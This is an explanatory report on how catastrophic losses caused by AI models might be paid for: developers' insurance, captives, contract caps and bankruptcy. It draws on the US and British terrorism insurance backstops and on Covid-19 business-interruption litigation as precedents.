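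Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because investors who lose money find it harder to sue over a risk they were warned about. Anthropic's warning therefore doesn't measure what insurers can pay. But it is consistent with the arithmetic of correlated losses, and Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by telling investors that it was underinsured.

The prospectus also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, according to Sellers. After a disaster, this insurance would mostly pay claims by shareholders whose stock had fallen, so Anthropic could have plenty of it and still have almost no cover for people the disaster injured.

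In the opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is fair, though a prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company's conduct affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a person harmed by Anthropic's model would need an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence.

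OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so it can keep its prospectus private until shortly before it starts marketing the shares. The *Financial Times* report therefore remains the main public evidence about OpenAI's insurance.

Google, Microsoft and Meta publish annual reports, but large American companies generally don't disclose their liability insurance limits in them. Alphabet, Google's parent, has told investors that it can't reasonably estimate the most it might owe under its promises to cover other companies' losses. All three can pay a great deal without insurance. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, Meta about $62 billion, and Microsoft about $102 billion in the year to June 2025.

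### What developers could pay from their own funds

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $10 billion claim would take less than 8% of that. The company also reported a net loss of about $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that this was mostly an accounting effect of its rising share price and that cash flow was positive.

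Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by October 2025. OpenAI has been spending that money, however. CBS News reported its valuation in 2026 as $852 billion. A high valuation helps a company raise money by selling new shares, but those shares would be worth much less just after its model caused a disaster.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Anthropic is not judgment-proof against a $10 billion claim while its business is healthy. It could become so if the disaster also drove away its customers, because it has committed to buying computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts these commitments at $895.4 billion, against third-quarter revenue of $17 billion.

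In a bankruptcy, the suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts. Suppose a developer failed with $100 billion left, its suppliers claimed $300 billion, and victims of its model claimed $10 billion with the same priority. Each creditor would get about 32 cents on the dollar, so victims would receive $3.2 billion and lose the other $6.8 billion. Victims might recover more than this, since suppliers could rent the computers to somebody else, which would reduce their claims. They could also recover less, because lenders with a claim on specific assets get paid first.

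### How a captive works

OpenAI has discussed using investors' money to set up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures, according to PYMNTS. A captive is a formal kind of self-insurance, in which a firm pays for losses from its own funds.

Suppose a developer puts $700 million of its investors' money into a new subsidiary licensed as an insurer, known as a captive. The captive sells the developer a liability policy with a $700 million limit and invests the premium along with the original capital. If the developer owes $700 million after an accident, the captive pays the claim and has little left.

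The developer's investors have lost $700 million, just as they would have if the developer had kept the money in its bank account. A captive with one policyholder also gets none of the benefits of pooling risk.

A captive can pass most of a loss to outside companies by buying reinsurance. It might keep the first $100 million of any loss and pay reinsurers to take the next $600 million. On a $700 million loss, the developer's group would then bear $100 million plus the cost of the reinsurance. Owning a captive lets a firm buy directly from reinsurers, which often don't deal with ordinary businesses. But reinsurers worry about correlated AI losses as much as insurers do, so a developer that can't find $600 million of ordinary cover may not find $600 million of reinsurance either.

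The tax advantages are also doubtful for a developer. In the United States, a company can deduct premiums paid to an outside insurer, but not money it saves for future accidents. Premiums paid to a captive are deductible only if the arrangement counts as insurance, which requires the captive to take on the risk and spread it across enough policyholders. In guidance from 2002, the American tax authority accepted a captive that insured twelve subsidiaries of one group, and another that got more than half its premiums from unrelated customers. It rejected one that depended almost entirely on its parent. A developer with a single main operating company would probably fail the same test.

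Captives face lighter regulation than insurers that sell to the public. Vermont, a popular place to set them up, requires as little as $250,000 of capital for a captive with one owner, although the regulator can ask for more. State funds that protect customers of ordinary insurers generally don't pay the claims of a captive that fails.

A captive can still help victims because it sets money aside. If the developer in the bankruptcy example had placed $700 million in a captive, its computing suppliers could not normally take that money until the captive had paid claims on the policy. But some captives lend their money back to their owners, with the regulator's permission, and a loan to a bankrupt developer would be worth little. Some proposals for compulsory AI insurance would not let developers meet the requirement with a captive.

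### How contracts divide the loss

Contracts between developers and business customers commonly limit the developer's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose a retailer pays $2 million a year for a model, and a faulty update makes its pricing agent sell stock at a loss of $30 million. The retailer can recover at most $2 million from the developer.

The developer often bears the cost of copyright claims instead. If an illustrator sued the same retailer for $30 million over an image the model produced, the developer might have to pay all of it. Many AI contracts contain an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's costs if a third party sues. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began offering copyright indemnities to business customers in 2023, with conditions.

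Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities in its prospectus, according to Sellers. Such indemnities could be dangerous for a developer because one successful legal argument might work against thousands of its customers. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that courts have not authoritatively settled how copyright law applies to training AI models. A developer that offers an uncapped copyright indemnity bears its customers' correlated losses much as an insurer would, but usually without charging a separate premium.

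Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Nolan reported that Anthropic warns its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could lead customers to ask for extra contractual protections. Granting such protections would move some of the loss back to the developer.

A liability cap binds only the companies that signed the contract, so a pedestrian hit by a customer's delivery robot can still sue the developer for the full damage. The developer may then try to recover the money from the customer, because many contracts also require customers to indemnify the developer for claims caused by how they used the model.

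Courts do not always enforce liability caps. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which might defeat the cap. A developer that ignored clear warnings about its model could face the same argument from hundreds of customers.

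### Who would pay for a $10 billion loss

Suppose 200 building-management companies use AI agents to run heating and fire-safety systems. An update to the underlying model makes the agents switch these systems off during a cold week. Pipes burst, some buildings burn, and tenants and owners lose $10 billion.

The figures in this example are invented to show how the loss passes between parties, except for the developer's $300 million of outside insurance, which matches OpenAI's reported maximum. The developer also has $700 million in a captive insurer without reinsurance. Each of its 200 customers paid it $1 million in fees last year. Each customer has $10 million of liability insurance and can pay another $20 million, including anything it recovers from the developer, before going bankrupt. No AI exclusions apply, and governments pay for a fifth of whatever victims can't recover.

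| Who pays ($ billion) | Developer liable, with $50 billion available | Developer liable, with $4 billion available | Customers liable in equal shares | Nobody liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's outside insurers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's captive | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's other assets | 9.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Customers' insurers | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Customers' own funds | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
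| Victims and their own insurers | 0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Governments | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The developer and its captive pay $9.7 billion in the first case but only $200 million in the third, where the customers are liable. Each customer then owes victims $50 million but can pay only $30 million, even after recovering its $1 million in fees from the developer. The cap in the contracts protects the developer even if it has $50 billion in the bank.

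If insurers refused to cover the developer at all, a rich developer would pay the extra $300 million itself, and victims would still receive all of it. Victims would lose from the refusal only if the developer had run out of money. Exclusions in the customers' policies could matter more. If all 200 excluded AI, the customers' insurers would not pay their $2 billion, and the loss left to victims and governments would rise from $4 billion to $6 billion.

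A real court might divide the blame differently, holding the developer responsible for the faulty update and the building managers responsible for having no backup controls. In some American states, victims could then collect the full amount from any defendant who shares the blame. They would choose the developer if it had the most money, and the developer would have to pursue 200 customers for their shares. The last column would apply if the court decided that nobody had been careless, or if the victims could not prove what caused the failure.

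Victims would bear some losses even if the developer were clearly at fault. American courts generally don't let people sue strangers for negligence over purely financial harm. A shop in a flooded building could claim for its ruined stock, but a café across the street that lost a week's customers often could not. If $3 billion of the $10 billion were purely financial harm, the developer in the first column would owe $7 billion.

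The row for victims includes their own insurers, who might pay much of the loss. A home insurer would normally pay for a burst pipe whether or not an AI agent had turned off the heating. The insurer could sue the developer or the building manager to get its money back. An AI disaster could therefore produce large claims under household policies that don't mention AI.

Governments would also bear some of the cost when the developer pays in full, because companies can usually deduct compensation payments from their taxable profits. At the 21% federal tax rate, a developer that paid $9.7 billion could save about $2 billion in tax, which is as much as governments pay in the table when nobody is liable. But the developer would need enough profit to use the deduction, and might have to wait years. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567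 million in the third, according to Rijo.

### Whether a shortage of cover has held back a product

No frontier developer appears to have publicly slowed, limited or withdrawn a product because it lacked insurance. The best-known delays have other explanations. Anthropic cited the danger to global cybersecurity when it decided in April 2026 not to release its Claude Mythos model to the general public, Insurance Times (2026) reported. In November the company delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). That request suggests safety was again the main concern.

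EconoTimes reported that Anthropic also tells investors it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its tests show that a model needs more work, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. Liability may also influence such decisions, since executives who expect lawsuits have another reason to wait.

Any effect of missing insurance might be easier to find among customers than among developers. A hospital whose insurer excluded AI might decide not to buy a diagnostic model, and the developer would see only a lost sale. OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, have kept selling their models even though their insurance would not cover their largest possible losses.

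## Terrorism: insurers withdrew and governments stepped in

American businesses lost much of their terrorism cover within months of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the federal government restored it about a year later. The withdrawal was sudden and affected firms in most industries, so it gives some idea of what companies do when insurers refuse to cover a catastrophic risk. It is better evidence about whether companies stop operating than about whether they take more care.

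### How insurers withdrew

Before the September 11 attacks, commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers had not priced the risk, just as few have priced the silent cover for AI in today's policies. The attacks cost them about $32.5 billion, or about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office.

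Reinsurers withdrew first. Many of their contracts came up for renewal on January 1, 2002, and reinsurers do not need state regulators to approve their wording, so they could exclude terrorism immediately. Insurers then faced bearing losses they had previously passed on to reinsurers, and they asked the states for permission to exclude terrorism too. ISO, which now drafts AI exclusions, wrote the standard wording. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had approved it, but California and New York were among those that had not.

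ISO's terrorism exclusion for property was narrower than its AI forms. Unless the attack used nuclear, biological or chemical materials, the exclusion applied only if insured losses across the whole industry passed $25 million. A firm hit by a small bomb would still have had cover. This threshold was practical because the industry already estimated its total losses after disasters. Similar clauses are still uncommon for AI.

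After the withdrawal, insurers still covered terrorism under workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work, because the law in every state requires it.

### How the federal backstop works

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 and meant it to last three years. The Act created a backstop, a government promise to pay part of insurers' losses from a large attack. It covers most commercial property and liability insurance, but not home, life, health or professional liability insurance.

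| Part of the programme | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to offer | Insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. They set the price, and customers may decline |
| Certification | The Treasury secretary must certify the event as terrorism. It must cause at least $5 million in losses |
| Trigger | The government pays nothing until insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in a year |
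| Deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered types of insurance |
| Federal share | The government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible |
| Cap | Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above $100 billion in a year |
| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies |

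Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in the relevant premiums last year and now owes its customers $1 billion after a certified attack. It pays a $200 million deductible plus 20% of the remaining $800 million, or $160 million, for a total of $360 million. The government pays the other $640 million.

The government would later recover more than it spent. If insurers' own payments after an attack total less than a set amount ($58.7 billion in 2026), the Treasury must recover its spending up to that amount, plus another 40%. In this example, it would collect $896 million through a surcharge on all commercial policyholders in the covered types of insurance, including those that had declined terrorism cover. Their premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so the surcharge would equal less than 0.3% of one year's premiums.

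After a much larger attack, the government's cost would depend on which insurers had to pay. The last two columns below apply the 2026 rules to $100 billion of insured losses. In one, the losses fall on all insurers in proportion to their premiums, and in the other, only on insurers that together collect a tenth of the premiums.

| $ billion | One insurer loses $1 billion | $100 billion spread across all insurers | $100 billion concentrated on a tenth of the market |
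|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | 0.20 | 65.4 | 6.5 |
| Insurers' share above the deductible | 0.16 | 6.9 | 18.7 |
| Government payment | 0.64 | 27.7 | 74.8 |
| Surcharge the Treasury must collect | 0.90 | 0 | 46.9 |

Taxpayers could bear about $28 billion of the cost in either of the larger cases, though the Treasury may choose to collect more than the law requires. After a smaller attack, the programme works more like an expensive loan that all commercial policyholders repay.

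No attack has ever met the conditions. The Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and the programme has never paid a claim. The government also charges insurers nothing in advance for protection against the largest losses. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025.

### Why Britain's insurers pay for their guarantee

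Britain had faced the same problem a decade earlier. After the Irish Republican Army bombed London's financial district in 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain, and insurers said they would have to exclude it from commercial property policies. In 1993 the insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer owned by the insurers it covers.

An insurer that joins Pool Re must offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer that asks for it. The insurer pays the first part of any loss, and Pool Re pays the rest from premiums it has saved. If those savings run out, the government provides the money. Pool Re pays the government a yearly share of its premiums for this guarantee. The share was originally a tenth and rose to half in 2015. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims without using the guarantee.

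The British system charges only businesses that buy terrorism cover, and it collects the money before an attack. The American system collects from nearly every commercial policyholder, but only after an attack. Because the British system charges in advance, it can reward precautions, and Pool Re has offered discounts to owners who improve their security. The American surcharge doesn't depend on how well a policyholder protected its building, so it can't reward precautions.

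### Whether construction stopped

The strongest claims about the effects of American insurers' withdrawal concerned construction. Congress wrote in the 2002 Act that a widespread lack of terrorism cover "could seriously hamper ongoing and planned construction". Banks commonly require borrowers to insure the building that secures the loan, so an owner who could not buy terrorism insurance might not be able to borrow.

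In early 2002, Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, found examples of large projects that had been delayed or cancelled, with the lack of terrorism cover given as a main reason, but they did not find widespread damage to the economy. In September 2002, the credit rating agency Moody's downgraded about $4.5 billion of securities backed by mortgages on prominent buildings because the owners had too little terrorism insurance.

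Politicians most often quoted a figure from a survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, a property owners' lobby, which counted $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states stalled or cancelled for lack of cover. The group was campaigning for a backstop when it surveyed its members, and it still supports one. Its *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* calls the programme "a tremendous success". The survey also could not show how many of these projects would have stalled anyway. The country had just been through a recession, and many offices stood empty. Even if the whole figure is right, it is small compared with the more than $200 billion that Americans spent on private nonresidential construction in 2002 alone.

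If a lack of insurance had been holding construction back, it should have recovered after the Act passed. But the Congressional Budget Office concluded in 2005 that the Act had had little measurable effect on office construction or construction jobs. If firms had badly needed the cover, their share prices should have risen on news that made the Act more likely to pass. Jeffrey Brown and three other economists (2004) found that share prices in construction, banking and property mostly fell on such news. They suggested that investors may have expected the Act to crowd out better private solutions, or to reduce government aid after future attacks.

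Share prices are an indirect measure, and national figures could hide serious trouble in central Manhattan. Still, insurers' withdrawal probably delayed some large, prominent buildings whose lenders required cover, while most owners and lenders carried on without it.

### Why airlines nearly stopped flying

Airlines faced a more immediate problem. About a week after the attacks, aviation insurers gave seven days' notice that they were cancelling liability cover for war and terrorism. They then offered to restore it with a limit of only $50 million for harm to people and property on the ground. Lenders and aircraft lessors typically required far more, as did some governments. Without the required cover, many airlines would have had to ground their planes.

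Governments in the United States and Europe replaced the missing cover within days. The US government kept selling war-risk insurance to airlines until 2014, by which time private insurers were willing to cover them again. Because governments stepped in so quickly, nobody found out how long the airlines would have stayed grounded or what they would have done to win back their insurers.

Airlines are a closer comparison to AI developers than office owners are, because the insurance airlines were losing covered harm to other people. Airlines couldn't operate without this cover because their contracts and, in some countries, the law required it. No comparable rule stops OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing a model without enough insurance. Insurers' refusal to cover them would therefore be much less likely to interrupt their business, unless lenders, customers or governments started demanding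 proof of cover.

### What the backstop restored

Excluding workers' compensation, 27% of commercial policies included terrorism cover in 2003, the first full year of the American programme. The share was about 60% by 2006 and 76% in 2025, according to the Federal Insurance Office. By value, however, only 41% of insured property had terrorism cover in 2025, down from 51% the year before. The office could not tell whether policyholders had changed their minds about the risk or were responding to wider conditions in the insurance market.

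Terrorism cover is cheap. Where insurers charged for it between 2023 and 2025, the charge averaged 2.3% to 2.8% of the policy's premium. About 31% of policies, measured by premium, included it free. In 2025, terrorism cover in an ordinary policy cost about $27 per $1 million of limit. Separate terrorism policies, which buyers at greater risk tend to choose, cost $554 per $1 million.

The broker Aon told the Treasury that the programme had cut the price of property terrorism cover by about 80% and raised the share of customers buying it by roughly 130%. Aon earns money from arranging this insurance, and it credits the programme with all of the change since 2002, although fear of another attack on the same scale has also faded and insurers have better models of terrorism losses.

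Private insurers sell some terrorism cover entirely at their own risk. In 2025, about a quarter of the premiums for separate terrorism policies, some $212 million, paid for policies outside the federal backstop programme. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies therefore put it too strongly when he said that without the backstop "coverage can't happen" (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). But the market is small, and insurers that sell these policies can still rely on the backstop for the rest of their business, so it is hard to know how much cover would remain if the programme ended.

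Many insurers still exclude attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons, even though the government pays 80% of losses above the deductible. The Act allows this if the policy excludes such harm whatever its cause. Insurers have started to offer more of this cover, but reinsurance for it remains scarce, especially in the centers of large cities. Some of the worst AI disasters people worry about involve the same weapons. The programme suggests that when the government shares the cost with insurers, it can bring back cover for large but familiar losses, but many insurers will still refuse to cover the most extreme ones.

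### Whether owners spent more on security

An owner without insurance has more to lose from an attack, and so more reason to pay for guards, barriers or stronger windows. There is little evidence that owners responded this way. A 2003 survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, found that companies' security spending had risen by a median of 4% since September 11. That figure does not separate firms that had lost their insurance from those that had kept it, and firms had many other reasons to spend more after the attacks. Aviation regulators ordered the best-known precaution from this period, the reinforced cockpit door.

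More security spending by owners would not always have made the public safer. The economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued in 2005 that when one building becomes harder to attack, terrorists may attack a more vulnerable one instead. They saw this as a possible reason for governments to subsidize terrorism insurance, since uninsured owners might spend too much on security at their neighbors' expense.

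This argument does not carry over easily to AI, because the uninsured property owners were potential victims, whereas an AI developer may cause the harm. An owner who installs barriers mostly protects its own building, while a developer that tests its model more carefully mostly protects other people, who cannot test the model themselves. If refusing insurance led to the same extra effort in both cases, it would therefore do more good with a developer than with an office owner. But the developer has less reason to make that effort, because it pays for other people's losses only when a court makes it, while the owner of a bombed building loses the building whatever a court decides.

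### How the Treasury measures insurers' exposure

Since 2017, all but very small insurers in the programme have had to report their terrorism policies, prices and reinsurance to the Treasury every year. The Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack and asks larger insurers to estimate their losses and how much would fall on their own funds, their reinsurers and the government. Because these insurers all estimate losses from the same attack, the Treasury can work out a combined loss that no single insurer could calculate from its own data.

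The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, which also disrupted the cloud services they support. Insurers estimated $14.6 billion in losses. The government would pay $4.8 billion of that, then recover it through surcharges.

| $ billion | Losses |
|---|---|
| Property damage and injured workers | 1.6 |
| Cyber losses | 12.9 |
| Total (rounded) | 14.6 |

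Almost 90% of the loss came from cyber policies, many of which would belong to firms that have only data in Ashburn. Regulators could similarly ask insurers to estimate their losses if a shared AI model failed, although many insurers could only guess which of their customers use it.

The scenario also shows how the deductible favors captives. The government would pay nearly half of their losses, compared with about a quarter of other insurers' losses. The deductible depends on how much an insurer collects in premiums, which may be very little for a captive with one customer. If an AI developer's captive collected $50 million in relevant premiums, its deductible would be only $10 million. But this advantage would apply only to a certified terrorist attack.

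The Treasury has usually left liability claims out of these scenarios because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. Liability claims made up an estimated 12% of insured losses from September 11. They would probably make up a much larger share after an AI disaster, especially under the developer's own policies, so a data call for AI would have to include the losses that the Treasury finds hardest to estimate.

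The Federal Insurance Office has also modeled a ransomware worm spreading through a common operating system, using data on 61 insurers that together collected $4.17 billion in cyber premiums. Their modeled losses were $3.3 billion in the worst year in 100 and $49.2 billion in the worst year in 1,000. The larger loss equals almost 12 years of premiums, but it would occur in a year rarer than the 1-in-200 year used as the solvency standard. The model left out exclusions and reinsurance, so insurers would probably pay less than this themselves, and policyholders would bear any excluded losses.

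### Whether the programme covers cyber or AI losses

The American programme was due to expire at the end of 2027, but Congress has voted to extend it to the end of 2034. The Senate passed the extension unanimously in September 2026, and the House passed it by 379 votes to 23 on December 8, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site LegiList. The bill then went to President Trump to sign. Congress created the programme to give private insurers three years to find their own solution, and this is its fifth extension.

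Congress acted a year early because insurers were already negotiating policies that ran beyond 2027 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). When earlier renewals came late, some businesses received policies that would have cancelled their terrorism cover if the law expired. The law did expire for 12 days in January 2015. A temporary backstop can become difficult to remove because insurers design their policies around it and prepare to withdraw whenever it is in doubt.

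The Senate bill changes only the expiry date. The House earlier passed a version that would have raised the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029, but the final bill leaves that out. Neither version added AI accidents to the programme.

The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the Act applies to cyber policies within the covered types of insurance. A cyberattack would still have to meet every other condition, including certification. The American Academy of Actuaries warned the Treasury that identifying who was behind an attack could take a long time. Britain's Pool Re has covered property damage from cyberterrorism since 2018.

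The American law would cover an AI disaster only if it was also terrorism. The Act requires a violent or dangerous act by "an individual or individuals" trying to coerce the American public or government. It could apply if a group used AI to plan an attack on a power station. It would not apply if a faulty update shut the station down, and almost certainly not if an AI agent did so without human instruction. A government backstop for those losses would need a new law.

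An AI exclusion might remove cover for a terrorist attack. If a factory's liability policy excluded any injury arising out of generative AI, the insurer could argue that it owed nothing for an attack that terrorists planned with a chatbot, just as it can for an attack with nuclear or biological weapons. If the insurer paid nothing, the government would have nothing to reimburse.

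## Pandemics: exclusions written in advance and losses paid by the state

American insurers excluded terrorism only after paying for the September 11 attacks, but they wrote an exclusion for viruses in 2006, fourteen years before Covid-19 closed millions of businesses. Firms therefore had time to buy special cover or save. Few seem to have done so, and governments paid far more than insurers did.

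### Why policies require physical damage

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses while it cannot operate. If a kitchen fire shuts a restaurant for three months, property insurance pays for a new kitchen, and business interruption insurance pays the rent, wages and lost profit. An estimated 30% to 40% of small business owners have this cover, according to *Business Interruption and Business Owner Policy*, a guide from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators.

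The standard American form pays only if the closure results from "direct physical loss of or damage to property". It also pays when authorities bar access to a business, but normally only if a covered event, such as a tornado, has damaged property nearby.

This requirement limits correlated losses, because most fires and burst pipes close only a few businesses at a time. It also gives the insurer something to inspect. Without the requirement, an insurer might have to pay for losses caused by recessions. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group, points out in *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021) that in a pandemic it is hard to separate the income a firm loses because it has to close from the income it would have lost anyway as customers stayed at home.

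But the wording was open to dispute. According to *COVID-19 and Business-Income Insurance* (Miller, Lewis and Kozak, 2023), the forms required "damage" or "destruction" from 1902 to 1970. Later forms referred to "loss" as well as damage, without defining it. During Covid-19, policyholders argued that "loss" had to mean something more than damage, such as losing the use of a dining room. They had some precedent, since a federal court in New Jersey had ruled in 2014 that an ammonia leak caused physical loss by making a factory unusable, though the building was intact.

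### The 2006 virus exclusion

Insurers learned from the 2003 SARS epidemic that a disease could produce business interruption claims. The hotel chain Mandarin Oriental collected $16 million. In July 2006, amid fears of an avian flu pandemic, ISO filed an exclusion with regulators across the United States. It removed cover for loss caused by "any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" capable of causing illness, and applied to lost income as well as property. Claims Journal (2006) reported that a smaller drafting organization, whose forms and rating data more than 600 insurers used, filed its own version that autumn.

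ISO's circular *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006) told regulators that property policies "have not been a source of recovery" for contamination by disease. If that was true, the exclusion removed no cover, and insurers had no reason to cut premiums. Policyholder groups disputed it in a court brief (United Policyholders, 2021), arguing that courts had already found physical loss where a danger to health affected a property only temporarily. On their account, insurers had removed silent cover without cutting premiums. Law360's *Regulatory Estoppel Does Not Invalidate the Virus Exclusion* replied that nobody had misled the regulators.

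The Mandarin Oriental payment is weak evidence against ISO, because an Asian hotel chain probably did not have a standard American policy. But ISO conceded in its circular that insurers and customers might disagree about whether contamination was property damage, so it was evidently not certain that the old wording excluded losses from viruses. That uncertainty was a good reason to write an exclusion, but it also suggests that some customers gave up possible coverage.

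State regulators found in 2020 that 83% of business interruption policies already excluded viruses or pandemics, and 98% required physical loss. NFIB, a small-business lobby, says in *Bill to Require Insurers Provide Summary of Business Interruption Policies* (2021) that most owners were unaware of the virus exclusions in their policies.

### How American courts ruled

Businesses filed well over 1,000 lawsuits against their insurers. Most insurers responded with a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge end the case because the claim would fail even if every fact the policyholder alleged were true. Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tracked the cases and counted the results up to March 2021 (Baker 2021).

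| Motions to dismiss that insurers won | Policy with a virus exclusion | Policy without one |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | 125 of 130 (96%) | 56 of 66 (85%) |
| State courts | 18 of 29 (62%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| All courts | 143 of 159 (90%) | 63 of 88 (72%) |

Virus exclusions helped insurers in both state and federal court, but which court heard the case mattered at least as much. Policyholders without an exclusion lost more often in federal court than policyholders with one did in state court. These cases were not a random sample, though. Aylward (2020) noted in *Going Viral* that relatively few early lawsuits involved policies with virus exclusions, perhaps because many lawyers were working for a share of the winnings and preferred easier cases.

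Insurers did better as the cases went on. By March 2022, they had won more than 78% of 194 such rulings in state courts and more than 95% of 598 in federal courts, according to Claims Journal (2022). Federal appeals judges also held that the lack of a virus exclusion did not mean a policy covered viruses. A Houston jury awarded $12 million to Baylor College of Medicine, the only policyholder to win at trial, but a Texas appeals court overturned the verdict, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Judges Wipe Out Business Interruption Policyholders’ First (And Only) COVID Win*.

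Some state supreme courts were more receptive. In September 2022, Vermont's became the first to let such a claim go ahead, according to Anderson Kill (2023), a law firm that represents policyholders. Two decisions in North Carolina come close to isolating the effect of a virus exclusion. In December 2024, the state's supreme court ruled that restaurants closed by government order had suffered "direct physical loss", and their insurer had to pay. Their policies had no virus exclusion (Baker 2020, *Motion to Dismiss Box Score Update*). On the same day, the court rejected a clothing retailer's claim because its policy excluded viral contamination.

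Badly drafted exclusions gave insurers less protection. A Florida gynecology practice's policy excluded losses from "fungi, wet rot, dry rot, bacteria or virus", but a federal judge refused to dismiss its claim, finding that a pandemic did not logically belong with the pollutants in the list (Insurance Journal, *Insurers Winning Most, But Not All, COVID-19 Business Interruption Lawsuits*, 2020). Another federal judge in Florida enforced similar wording. Insurers that clearly exclude AI can therefore expect to win most disputes over the exclusion, while those that rely on old, undefined terms may get different rulings in different states.

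### Why British insurers lost

Some British policies covered business closures that involved no physical damage. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, brought a test case on 21 sample wordings so that thousands of businesses would not have to sue separately. The outcome affected about 700 policies from more than 60 insurers, and up to 370,000 policyholders, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021).

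A typical clause covered losses from any case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the business. Suppose a pub had one case of Covid-19 nearby when the government closed every pub in the country. The UK Supreme Court held in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021) that one local case was enough for the clause to apply, because every case in the country was an equally effective cause of the national measures. It rejected the insurers' argument that the local case had not caused the closure, since the government would have ordered it anyway.

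The court also stopped insurers from reducing payments on the ground that the pandemic would have hurt the pub's trade even without the closure. To do so, it overruled an earlier decision that had let a New Orleans hotel's insurer avoid paying for income the hotel would have lost anyway because a hurricane had devastated the city around it.

By March 2023, insurers had paid £1.41 billion in final settlements and another £295 million in interim payments, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). The average settlement was about £38,000.

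British policyholders won mainly because their policies explicitly covered disease, whereas most American policies required physical loss and excluded viruses. British insurers had probably priced this cover for local outbreaks, such as food poisoning at a hotel, and then had to pay for a national one. The same could happen with affirmative AI cover if an insurer priced it for errors at one firm and a model used by all its customers then failed.

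### Who paid for the closures

By November 2020, American insurers had received 210,454 Covid-19 claims, closed 84% of them without payment, and paid $420 million in total, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation. The insurers' trade association, APCIA, estimated that closures were costing small businesses between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. Even the lower figure is about 600 times what insurers had paid. The estimate dates from the worst weeks of the pandemic, so later months were probably less costly, and APCIA was using it to argue that insurers could not pay. But even a tenth of the lower figure would be about 60 times what insurers had paid.

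*Uninsurability of Mass Market Business Continuity Risks from Viral Pandemics* (Hartwig 2020), which set out APCIA's case, estimated that small businesses with business interruption insurance could lose up to $223 billion a month. Paying for those losses would have used up American property and casualty insurers' $800 billion of capital in 3.6 months. Homeowners and drivers would then have had trouble collecting on their own policies. The exclusions left businesses with the loss but protected the insurers' other policyholders.

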